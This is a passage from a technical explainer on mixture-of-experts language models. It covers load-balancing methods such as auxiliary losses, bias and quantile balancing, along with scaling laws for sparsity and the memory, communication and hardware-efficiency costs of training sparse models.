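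The balancing loss sums fᵢPᵢ over the experts, where fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Only P has a gradient, because f is a count, so the loss falls when probability moves from busy experts to idle ones. For a single token with probabilities pᵢ, the derivative of the sum with respect to expert j's score is proportional to pⱼ(fⱼ − Σ fᵢpᵢ). If the probabilities and the token shares are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 0.126 for the first expert and −0.042 for each of the others. The balancing loss therefore pushes the first score down and the other three up, regardless of which expert suits the token best. Fedus and colleagues tried weights for this loss from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the loads quickly without interfering with the main loss.

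The formula is only a proxy for even loads, and it can give a better score to uneven ones. Suppose a router with two experts sends 60 per cent of tokens to the first with probability 0.51, and 40 per cent to the second with probability 0.9. The average probabilities are then 0.346 and 0.654, and the formula gives 0.94, where lower is better and perfect balance gives 1. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, a 2026 paper, notes that giving the formula a larger weight makes routing more even but can harm the main task when the balancing gradient conflicts with specialisation.

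### Full experts and dropped tokens

A penalty makes the experts' loads roughly equal on average, but loads can still be uneven in a particular batch. If each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens per batch, as in GShard, some experts may be sent more than they can process. Fedus and colleagues call this limit the expert capacity and define it as the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a capacity factor.

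With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 250 places. If the router sends 560 tokens to the first expert and 80 to each of the others, 310 tokens do not fit in the first expert, while the others have 170 empty places each. The dropped tokens skip the layer. Keeping them all would require a capacity factor of 2.8, and the processors would then spend most of their time on empty places.

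With a balancing loss, Fedus and colleagues' models typically dropped fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, however many experts they had. Doubling each expert's capacity, by raising the capacity factor from 1.0 to 2.0, therefore barely improved predictions after the same number of training steps, and it slowed training from 1,000 to 860 examples per second.

Performance also depends on which tokens are dropped. Riquelme and colleagues' image model fills the places in order of the router's scores, so it drops the tokens with the lowest scores. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) found that this ordering improved performance significantly, especially with one expert per token.

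### Keeping the scores small

Many sparse models add another penalty, the router z-loss, which Zoph and colleagues introduced in *ST-MoE* (2022). For each token, it squares the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the router's scores, then averages the results over the batch. It does not balance the load among the experts. The four scores in the running example give a logarithm of 2.45, or 6.0 when squared. Adding 10 to every score would raise the penalty to 155 without changing the softmax shares.

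The penalty makes training more stable by keeping the router's scores small, because small scores have much smaller rounding errors. In the 16-bit format that Fedus and colleagues used, numbers between 128 and 256 are rounded to whole numbers. Scores of 130.4 and 129.6 would both become 130, and a split of 69 to 31 per cent between two experts would become an even one. The penalty is used together with the 32-bit router calculation that Fedus and colleagues had adopted for the same reason.

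### Letting the experts choose

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues proposed reversing the selection. The router still scores every pair of token and expert, but each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number. If that number is k times the number of tokens in the batch, divided by the number of experts, the total work is the same as in top-k routing. Every expert gets the same load, so none overflows and the model needs no balancing loss. Shazeer and colleagues' translation models had used a similar rule during training.

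When experts pick the tokens, the work is spread unevenly across tokens rather than across experts. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* observes that several experts commonly pick the same token while no expert picks some others. A token that no expert picks skips the layer, just as a dropped token does. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) presents this unevenness partly as an advantage, since the model can spend more computation on some tokens than on others.

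However, letting experts choose their tokens has a serious flaw in a model that writes text. A language model trains on whole passages at once but has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone, so the attention step hides later tokens. When experts choose, whether an expert takes a token depends on how that token scores against every other token in the batch, including later ones. If the fifth word loses its place with an expert because the sixth scored higher, the fifth word's numbers then contain information about the sixth, which the model is supposed to be predicting.

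Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information about later tokens could leak this way. With nine sparse layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, the pattern of choices can carry 50 bits per token. About 17 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000. In a training run designed to reveal the leak, the loss fall was abnormal, at about 10 per cent. Such a model learns to use information about later tokens that it will not have when it generates text. Wang and colleagues were advocating their own method, but the flaw follows from the selection rule.

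Letting experts choose their tokens cannot leak information about later tokens when the model already has the whole input. According to the survey, Komatsuzaki and others used expert choice in an image model and in the half of a text model that reads the input, and kept ordinary top-k routing in the half that writes the output. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert choice to models that generate a passage by revising all its positions together.

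### A bias instead of a loss

The alternative that Wang and colleagues proposed has become one of the main ways to balance the load among experts in language models, and their company, DeepSeek, used it in DeepSeek-V3. Each expert has a number called a bias. The router adds the biases to its scores when it selects the top k experts, but computes the gate values from the original scores. After each training step, the program counts the tokens each expert received. It then subtracts a small fixed amount, commonly 0.001, from the bias of every expert that received more than an equal share, and adds the same amount to the biases of the others.

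Suppose a token's scores for four experts are 0.80, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.30, and k = 2, so the token goes to the first two. If the second expert is overloaded and the third underloaded, the gap of 0.02 between them shrinks by 0.002 at each step, and after ten steps the token is about to switch to the third expert. After the switch, the third expert's gate value is still based on its original score of 0.68. The tokens that switch are those with almost equal scores for the two experts. A balancing loss, by contrast, changes the router's weights, which affect every token's scores.

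Because the bias has no gradient, it does not interfere with training the rest of the network to predict text. Its step size does need to suit the scale of the router's scores. Su (2026), in *MoE World Tour*, points out that 0.001 works for scores between 0 and 1 and that other scales need a different value. He adds that some layers remain hard to balance even with a suitable step size, particularly in very large models and in the first few layers, which designers often make dense to avoid the problem.

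The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can make this worse. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) compares AdamW, the usual optimizer, with the newer Muon. At the end of training a large model, the busiest expert in the first sparse layer received 1.07 times its fair share of tokens under AdamW and between 2.2 and 2.8 times under Muon. In a probe of early training under Muon, the router's scores in that layer had fallen close to zero, and for a thousand steps the biases determined most of the choices, largely regardless of the token. In further tests, adjusting the biases faster removed most of the extra overload and changed the loss by less than 0.01.

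### Balanced over which tokens?

All these methods count over a batch, and the size of that batch matters. In a large training run, each processor processes its text in small portions called microbatches, and the program updates the parameters only after many of them. The simplest way to implement a balancing loss is to calculate it separately for each microbatch, which may hold only a few documents.

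With two experts and two microbatches, one of computer code and one of French, the first expert might handle all the code and the second all the French. The Switch formula then gives 2 for each microbatch, the worst possible value for two experts. When the formula is calculated over both microbatches together, the same division of labour gives 1, the value for equal shares.

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba made this argument in *Demons in the Detail* (2025). They instead added up the token counts from all processors before calculating the loss, which requires sending only a few extra numbers. In models with up to 42.8 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, balancing over the global batch improved perplexity and results on downstream tasks, and made the experts much more specialised by domain. Some of the harm attributed to balancing losses may therefore have come from applying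 them to too little text at a time.

But global balance does not solve the hardware problem. In the example, the processor with the first expert does all the work while the model processes the code, and the other waits. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, measured both kinds of imbalance in a model with 256 experts, six of which run on each token. In the least balanced layer, the busiest expert had 1.74 times its fair share over a whole training step, but 6.38 times within a microbatch. A fixed bias cannot correct this, because it applies to every microbatch alike, and an expert that is overloaded in one may be idle in the next.

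### Quantile balancing

A bias that moves in fixed steps responds to whether an expert has too many or too few tokens, but not to how far it is from its target. Su proposed calculating the right bias directly. He treats routing as an assignment problem: find the allocation with the highest total score in which every token gets exactly k experts and every expert gets the same number of tokens. Linear programming shows that the right set of biases, one number per expert, produces exactly this allocation when the program subtracts them from the scores and each token takes its top k experts.

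To find the bias values, the program first works out each token's cutoff, the adjusted score that an expert must exceed to be among that token's top k. It then compares each expert's own scores with the cutoffs. Suppose an expert should receive two of eight tokens. Its scores are above the cutoffs by 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for four tokens and below them for the rest, so it currently receives four. A bias of −0.4 leaves exactly two above the cutoff. The program finds this bias from the point in the ranking that separates the desired quarter of the tokens from the rest. Such a point is called a quantile, which gives quantile balancing its name. Reaching the same bias in steps of 0.001 would have taken about 400 updates. Because all the biases change together, the cutoffs also shift, and the loads usually need a few rounds to settle.

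Su warns against computing new biases from a batch and then using them to route the same batch, because later tokens would then influence the routing of earlier ones, as they do when experts choose tokens. The program must route each batch with the old biases and apply the new ones from the next step. Su reports that the method balanced even the first sparse layer, but showed no marked advantage in layers that fixed steps could already balance.

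Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, adopted quantile balancing for Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896 experts on each token. Kimi's announcement of the model (2026) states that at this level of sparsity "routing and optimization become first-order challenges" and that quantile balancing removes a sensitive setting. Moonshot also trained K3 with a variant of Muon, the optimizer that made the first layer hard to balance in the comparison with AdamW.

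Finding an exact quantile takes a lot of work when a batch has millions of tokens spread over many machines. Moonshot uses a histogram instead, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Each machine counts how many of its tokens' margins fall in each bin, the machines add up their counts once per step, and the program reads the quantile from the total, accurate to the width of a bin. Su had suggested an approximation that takes less work, which computes a quantile for each part of the batch and averages them.

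Neitemeier and colleagues found a way to compute the exact quantile with little overhead. They use two 256-bin histograms, one to find the right range and one to find the exact 16-bit number within it. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, replacing the averages with exact quantiles reduced the busiest expert's load from 1.92 to 1.74 times its fair share, and predictions improved on all six test sets. They ran each version only once, so part of that improvement may be due to chance.

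### Even loads and uneven text

Balanced loads use the hardware more efficiently because a sparse layer finishes only when its busiest processor does. If one processor has 2.8 times the average work, a processor with an average load is idle 64 per cent of the time. The waste continues after training, and *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points to the cost of GPUs that hold idle experts while a model is in use.

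Training text is not divided evenly among subjects, though. If 40 per cent of it is code and 1 per cent is Latin, a hundred equally loaded experts could divide the work by subject only if about forty handled code and one handled Latin. This might be a sensible use of parameters, since common material warrants more of them. But equal loads would require this split even if code were not forty times as hard to learn, and in a microbatch containing only code, they would require the Latin expert to process code.

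Neitemeier and colleagues' experiments give an idea of what local evenness costs. On top of exact quantile balancing, they tried two ways of correcting loads within each microbatch. One was the GShard loss. The other, their own load-error injection, adds a push to the gradient of each expert's scores in proportion to its overload. They measured prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better, and averaged it over six test sets:

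| Method, after 100 billion tokens | Busiest expert, whole step | Busiest expert, microbatch | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantile balancing alone | 1.74 | 6.38 | 0.657 |
| With the GShard loss | 1.71 | 5.71 | 0.685 |
| With the GShard loss, bounded | 1.74 | 5.30 | 0.676 |
| With load-error injection | 1.60 | 4.49 | 0.676 |
| With load-error injection, bounded | 1.60 | 4.52 | 0.672 |

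All four corrections made the microbatches more even but the average prediction slightly worse. After 500 billion tokens, this disadvantage had disappeared. The model with bounded load-error injection answered 48.56 per cent of test questions correctly, against 48.25 per cent without it, and its busiest expert had 5.15 times its fair share within a microbatch instead of 6.14. With single runs and differences this small, the experiments show no large loss of quality, but none of the corrections made the microbatches nearly even.

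Moonshot balances the work across processors separately. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that loads can be skewed for short periods even when a router is balanced overall, and that K3's training software, MoonEP, responds by copying experts during training. If one expert is in heavy demand in a microbatch, several processors hold a copy and split its tokens. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls the result "perfectly balanced". Neurohive reports that Moonshot proved that a plan with exactly equal work always exists, and that no processor needs more extra experts than the total number of experts divided by the number of processors. A processor normally holds that many experts, so the copies at most double the space it needs for them. The router can then send a page of code to a few experts without holding up the cluster, but the copying uses more memory and adds traffic between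 processors.

The biases may still influence what the experts appear to do. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examines Kimi-VL, an earlier Moonshot model that reads images as well as text and uses DeepSeek's kind of bias. With the biases on, 144 of its experts handled only images. When the experimenters set the biases to zero in the finished model, that number fell to 53, and the share of image routing that went to the eight busiest experts in each layer rose from 27 to 54 per cent. Switching off the image-only experts lowered test scores by at most two points. Balancing had spread the image tokens to experts that would otherwise have received few of them, and this produced most of the apparent vision specialists.

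## How much does sparsity gain over a dense network?

The gain from sparsity depends on which dense network is used for comparison. A sparse model predicts text better than a dense one that does the same arithmetic per token, but it needs far more memory. It does much less arithmetic than a dense model of the same total size, but each token can use only a small part of its parameters. Shazeer and colleagues held the arithmetic roughly constant in 2017. Many later studies instead measure how much more computation a dense model would need to predict text equally well.

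### Total and active parameters

Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write the two sizes of a sparse model as two sums:

total = A + N · e

active = A + K · e

N is the number of experts in each layer that the router can choose from, and K is the number it selects for each token. The parameter count of one expert, summed over all layers, is e. A is the number of parameters that every token uses, including those in attention and the routers.

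Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them. It has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. These totals imply about 5.7 billion parameters per expert and 1.7 billion for everything else. Deng (2026) points out in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that the name wrongly suggests eight complete models of 7 billion parameters, or 56 billion in total. Only the feed-forward network in each layer has eight versions. Mixtral does about twice the feed-forward arithmetic of Mistral's dense 7-billion-parameter model, because it runs two networks of the same size where the dense model runs one.

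Tao and colleagues collected the figures that makers have published for 20 models. These are nine of them:

| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer | Experts run per token | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 8 | 2 | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 2024 | 128 | 2 | 480 | 17 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
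| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 512 | 10 | 397 | 17 | 4.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 512 | 22 | 550 | 55 | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 384 | 8 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |

The shares are approximate because makers round their parameter counts and don't all count the same components. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold and active parameters only 1.3-fold. Alibaba's Qwen models grew in total size while their active size shrank. But newer models are not always sparser. Snowflake Arctic used 3.5 per cent of its parameters per token in 2024, while Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 10 per cent. Kimi K3 also uses a slightly larger share than Kimi K2.5.

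Kimi K3 runs 1.8 per cent of its routed experts but uses 3.7 per cent of its parameters. Based on these percentages, roughly 55 billion of its 104 billion active parameters lie outside the routed experts, and running fewer experts would not reduce the computation those parameters require.

A fair estimate of the gain compares a sparse model with the smaller dense model that would predict equally well, and finding that dense model takes experiments. DeepSeek-V3 uses one eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so a dense model of the same size would do 18 times as much arithmetic. That factor overstates the gain, because the dense model would very probably predict better than V3 does. DeepSeek put V3's full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, according to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026).

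Companies are planning even larger models. Huxiu relays reports that DeepSeek is training a model of about 2 trillion parameters and intends to reach 8 trillion, and that ByteDance is preparing one of up to 10 trillion. Alibaba's chief executive has announced that its next model will have 5 to 10 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their models' sizes, and the figures in circulation are outside estimates.

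### Smaller, shared and compressed experts

Mixtral's experts are each as large as an ordinary feed-forward network. Later designs changed this in several ways, first by dividing the same capacity into smaller experts. DeepSeekMoE, which DeepSeek published in 2024, uses many small experts and runs more of them at once. If each of Mixtral's eight experts were split into four, a layer would have 32 experts, each a quarter of the original size, and running eight of them would take the same arithmetic as running two large ones. There are only 28 ways to choose two experts out of eight but more than ten million ways to choose eight out of 32, so the network can adapt its computation to each token much more precisely. Researchers measure this granularity by dividing the hidden width of an ordinary feed-forward network by that of one expert. It is 1 in Mixtral and would be 4 after the split.

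Small experts make the hardware less efficient. The router has to compute four times as many scores, and each token's list of numbers goes to eight experts instead of two. Each expert still receives a quarter of the tokens on average but does only a quarter as much arithmetic on each, so the arithmetic per number sent falls to a quarter.

DeepSeekMoE also added shared experts, which run on every token regardless of routing. A shared expert is meant to learn what nearly all tokens need, such as common grammar, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it separately. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert per sparse layer and Kimi K3 has two. Tao and colleagues show that the number of shared experts means little by itself. If two experts receive the same input and the layer simply adds their outputs, one expert containing all the hidden units of both computes exactly the same function,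 because each hidden unit works independently of the others. Only the total width matters, unless the layer weights each shared expert differently for different inputs. An experiment that adds shared experts of a fixed size therefore tests the effect of more parameters and arithmetic, and cannot establish a benefit from having separate experts.

The third change reduces the traffic that small experts cause. Nvidia's LatentMoE, published in January 2026, compresses each token's list of numbers before sending it to the routed experts and expands the combined result afterwards. According to Deng, Kimi K3 uses a version with additions for numerical stability. Marin 535B-A23B, a model from an open project to develop language models, combines all these designs. Each layer has 384 routed experts, of which eight run, and two shared ones (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).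 The layer shortens a token's list from 6,144 numbers to 3,072, which halves the data sent to the experts and back (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*).

Compression also halves the number of weights in an expert of a given hidden width, since its matrices now connect the hidden units to 3,072 numbers instead of 6,144. A designer can use the saving to add more experts or to run more of them per token. But 3,072 numbers cannot hold everything that 6,144 can, so the routed experts receive a reduced description of the token.

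### Does the gain fade as models grow?

Researchers estimate the gain from sparsity with scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. For language models the loss is usually the logarithm of perplexity. A common form for dense models is

L = c + a/Nᵖ + b/Dᑫ

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. More parameters and more text both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns, towards a floor of c. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also indicates how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. In a sparse model, only the active parameters count towards that arithmetic.

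Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted a law with the number of experts E as a separate variable:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N · log E + d

Here N is the size of the dense model to which they added experts. Because of the combined term, c log N · log E, the effect of multiplying the number of experts by a given factor depends on b + c log N. They found b to be negative, so experts reduce the loss, but c to be positive, so the reduction shrinks as N grows. Beyond the size at which b and c log N cancel out, the formula predicts that adding experts does not help. If that were right, sparsity would be useful mainly in small and medium-sized models.

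Krajewski and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. Clark and colleagues had trained all their models on the same number of tokens, about 130 billion, and made every expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Larger models need more text, so a fixed number of tokens puts the largest ones at a disadvantage. Krajewski and colleagues varied both training length and granularity. When they chose the best values for each compute budget, the advantage over dense models widened with scale. The disagreement was therefore mainly about what to hold constant when extrapolating from the measurements, rather than about the measurements themselves. In practice, a company that trains a larger model will normally use more text as well.

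The gain from adding experts could also stay constant as models grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents alone. In the common formula, that would reduce a without changing p. If experts reduce a by 10 per cent and p is 0.3, the term a/Nᵖ falls by as much as if the model had 42 per cent more active parameters, whether it has one billion or one hundred billion.

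*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) measures the advantage directly. Its "efficiency leverage" is the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation a sparse model needs. The study trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. It found that leverage follows a power law in the activation ratio r, the share of experts that run:

leverage ∝ rᵅ, with α = a + d log C

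C is the training computation. The exponent α is negative, so running a smaller share of the experts increases the leverage. α becomes more negative as C grows, so the advantage widens with scale. Granularity, or how finely the experts are divided, also matters, and an intermediate value gives the best results.

For a budget of 10²² operations, an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent and a granularity of 12, the fitted law predicts a leverage of more than 7. Running one thirty-second of the experts should therefore cut computation by a factor of about seven, well short of 32. In the study's direct comparison, with training on one trillion tokens, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense one with 6.1 billion. This is good evidence for a large saving at that size, but a single pair of models cannot confirm that the saving keeps growing.

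*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) likewise reports that Marin's sparse 67-billion-parameter model, Snowball, beat the project's older 32-billion-parameter dense model on the tests originally chosen for the dense one. Snowball has twice as many parameters to store, but it has one sixteenth as many active parameters and used a tenth of the training computation. The training data and methods had also changed, so sparsity accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

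The largest uncertainty is whether results from small training runs hold for much larger models. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) fits its law to runs of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, but the law is meant to guide models of about 10²⁴, more than 3,000 times the largest run. The paper also takes its sparsity, 8 of 288 experts, from earlier studies and the published configurations of large models rather than deriving the best value from its own experiments. By the usual formula, Marin 535B-A23B took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on its 18 trillion tokens. Nobody has published a dense model trained with the same data and methods at that scale, so the advantage of the largest sparse models is a prediction from smaller ones.

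### Knowledge and reasoning

A lower loss can come from knowing more facts or from reasoning better, and the scaling laws do not distinguish between the two. Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, argued that experts improve memory more than reasoning. They proved that a sparse model whose experts are too narrow cannot solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and links), however many experts it has, while a slightly wider dense model can. More experts do help with storing facts, because the router can send a token that needs one fact to an expert that holds it, and additional experts can hold more facts without any extra arithmetic per token.

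Their experiments agreed with the proof. As they added experts and kept the active parameters fixed, performance kept improving on tasks that required memory but levelled off on reasoning tasks. The proof covers only particular problems and particular limits on width, so it does not by itself establish that sparse models reason badly in general. The results on ordinary mathematics and language tests are stronger evidence, but only for the relatively small models tested.

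In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) trained families of models with different numbers of total and active parameters. Scores on memory tests improved steadily as total parameters increased, but scores on reasoning tests stopped improving and sometimes fell, even though the training loss continued to fall. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation scored higher on reasoning tests. Adding parameters without adding training text helped memory but could harm reasoning.

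Nakamura and colleagues found that the difference remained when they allowed more computation for answering, even though one might expect a model to compensate by writing out many intermediate steps, since each new token gives it another pass through the network. The difference also remained after additional training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. These results suggest that the sevenfold saving in computation, which *Towards Greater Leverage* defines by equal loss, overstates the saving for reasoning.

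Sparse models can nevertheless reason well. Huxiu cites Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3, which scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Both scores are close to those of the leading closed models of the time. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.5, so its results don't show that total size alone is enough. They are consistent with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that reasoning depends on active computation, but they don't test it, because K3 also differs from K2.5 in many other ways.

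Huxiu offers a reason why companies might want larger total parameter counts anyway. A model that works as an agent may search for information, read web pages, write code and deal with errors in one task. A weakness at any step can ruin the task, so breadth becomes more valuable, and increasing total parameters adds breadth with little extra computation. This is a commercial argument rather than an experimental result, though it fits the finding that additional experts mainly increase what a model knows.

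### Memory and traffic between processors

All these parameters take up memory. Wojdyla calculates that a common training method needs 16 bytes per parameter, to store the parameter at two levels of precision, its gradient, and two running averages that the optimizer uses. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes, which would fill the memory of more than 40 of the Nvidia B200 processors that Marin used, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. A dense model with 23 billion parameters, which would do roughly as much arithmetic per token, would fit on two.

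Running a finished model doesn't require the gradients and running averages, but it does require all the experts. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer called it a misconception that a sparse model avoids reading the weights of unused experts. Services process many users' requests together in large batches, and each batch uses all the experts. Sparsity saves arithmetic, because each expert processes only a small part of the batch.

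If Kimi K3's router spread its choices evenly and independently, a single token would use 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, but a batch of 256 tokens would use 99 per cent of them. Each expert would process fewer than five tokens on average. Shazeer pointed out that modern processors need to do hundreds of operations for each piece of data they load to work efficiently. Giving every expert 300 tokens would require a batch of about 17,000. Sparse models are therefore best suited to services with many simultaneous users. Someone who runs one on a single computer needs almost as much memory but cannot fill the batches.

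The time tokens take to reach their experts depends on the connections between processors. Within a rack, each of Marin's processors can send up to 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but connections between racks carry only 50. Suppose one rack of 64 processors holds all the experts and trains on 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens each. If each token is represented by 3,072 two-byte numbers and goes to eight experts, every sparse layer sends about 206 gigabytes to the experts, or 3.2 gigabytes per processor. At full speed, this takes 3.6 milliseconds within the rack, compared with 64 milliseconds over the slower connections.

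The results also have to be sent back, and training repeats both transfers when it computes the gradients. For Marin's 48 layers, all the transfers take about 0.7 seconds per batch within the rack and 12 seconds over the slower connections. Without the compression, both times would double. These are lower limits because connections rarely run at full speed, though processors can do some arithmetic while they wait.

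The alternative is to move the experts instead of the tokens. In fully sharded data parallelism, each processor stores part of every layer's weights and collects the rest from the others shortly before using them. The Marin team first planned to train a model of 360 billion parameters this way, the largest that fitted in one rack. Roughly 97 per cent of its weights belonged to experts, and every processor would have had to collect them even though each token used only a few experts. By keeping the experts in place and sending the tokens to them, the team could increase the model to 535 billion parameters with the same active size of about 23 billion.

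### From arithmetic to hours

Because of these costs, a model that needs half as much arithmetic does not necessarily train in half the time. Tao and colleagues express this with a simple formula:

H_sparse / H_dense = (F_sparse / F_dense) × (R_dense / R_sparse)

The number of GPU-hours needed to reach a chosen quality is H = F/R, where F is the useful arithmetic required and R is the useful arithmetic a GPU completes in an hour. In a hypothetical example, a sparse model needs half the arithmetic of a dense one. With inefficient software, it reaches the target only 1.08 times as fast as the dense model, because the processors spend so much time on other work. With better software, it is 1.67 times as fast.

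*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, 2024) compared a sparse model trained at the research institute Ai2 with an equivalent dense model. The sparse model had 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, and trained twice as fast. The accompanying paper put the saving in arithmetic at about threefold, so slower processing reduced the gain by about a third.

Part of the extra work grows with the total number of parameters, because training must store a gradient for every expert and update all its weights at each step, even if that expert processed few tokens. In a dense model this work grows with the useful arithmetic and usually remains a small part of the total, but in a sparse model each added expert increases it while the useful arithmetic stays the same. Tao and colleagues call this the capacity tax. Routing adds further work: sorting the tokens, sending them to the experts, handling uneven batches,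 and putting the results back in order.

Ai2 rebuilt its training software to reduce both kinds of overhead and released it in October 2026. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a system for training sparse models with a trillion parameters or more. The old software collected all the expert weights for every small batch, while the new version keeps them in place. On eight Nvidia B300 processors, a sparse model with 47 billion parameters processed 52,000 tokens per second per processor, up from 19,400. This 2.7-fold improvement is over Ai2's own earlier software, not a competitor's, as AI Founders emphasises in *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026).

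A second result shows more directly how much sparsity affects speed. With the new software, Ai2 increased the number of experts per layer from 8 to 128 and still ran four per token. The total grew from 4.6 to 47 billion parameters, which all had to fit in memory, but speed fell by less than 5 per cent. However, the test used a model of only eight layers on a single machine, where communication is fast, and random routing, which keeps the experts evenly loaded. A trained router distributes tokens less evenly, so a real training run would probably slow down more.

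Larger tests went up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 processors. In five configurations, the processors did useful arithmetic at 34 to 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum rate in 16-bit precision, although the largest configuration raised its percentage by using faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. All five again used random routing and measured only speed, so they do not show how good a model of that size would be or how long it would take to train. Wojdyla gives 21.5 per cent for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, in a real training run with a trained router. The two projects used different hardware and software, so the gap between their figures does not measure how much real routing reduces efficiency.

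Saving memory can also slow training. The program can discard each layer's intermediate results and recalculate them when it computes the gradients, instead of storing them. In Ai2's comparison, doing this in every layer reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth. The team also tried to save time by running communication and arithmetic simultaneously. In some cases this slowed the arithmetic by more than it saved, because both need the same hardware at the same time.

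### How sparse should a model be?

If only arithmetic mattered, the best model would be as sparse as possible. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained sparse models at Amazon with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They fitted a law for the loss as a function of total size, sparsity (the share of parameters that a token does not use), granularity and training tokens. For any fixed amount of arithmetic, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the highest value in their range, though additional sparsity may begin to hurt beyond it. With 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, the best sparsity was 98.5 per cent, which means storing 67 parameters for each one used.

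Sarkar and colleagues then replaced the fixed amount of arithmetic with a fixed amount of hardware time, four machines with B200 processors for five days. Very sparse models use the processors less efficiently, so they complete less useful arithmetic in that time and train on fewer tokens. Beyond a sparsity of 96 per cent, the machines could no longer deliver the 3.3 × 10²¹ operations that the first calculation assumed. The best sparsity was now below the maximum, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than at 98.5 per cent, which corresponds to a perplexity about 3 per cent lower. To check the rankings, they trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters. As predicted, the order changed when they compared the models by hardware time instead of arithmetic.

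Earlier work had suggested that the best sparsity depends on which resources are limited. Abnar and colleagues found in 2025 that it varies with the limits on total parameters and training computation. Ludziejewski and colleagues, also in 2025, found that adding experts reduces the loss at a given amount of arithmetic per token but takes up memory, so a limit on memory favours fewer experts. No single number of experts is therefore best for a given computing budget. A company with fast connections between its processors can make good use of a sparser model than a company with slow connections can, even if both do the same amount of arithmetic.

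The division of computation between the experts and the rest of the network also matters. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the share of arithmetic that goes to the experts rather than to attention. The best share for the experts rose with the amount of training computation, and it rose more steeply in less sparse models. A share that suits a small experiment may therefore be too low for a much larger model.

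Marin's choice shows how much practical limits can matter. The team had 768 processors from July 2026 and wanted the best model it could train by December. Dial writes that the training speed they could actually achieve influenced the design more than how efficiently it learned from each token or how fast the finished model would run. Each week they asked whether spending another week improving the software would produce a better model by the deadline than starting immediately. They also stayed close to designs that had already trained without trouble, because a slightly lower predicted loss would have been of little use if the run had failed.

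## How well do routers choose?

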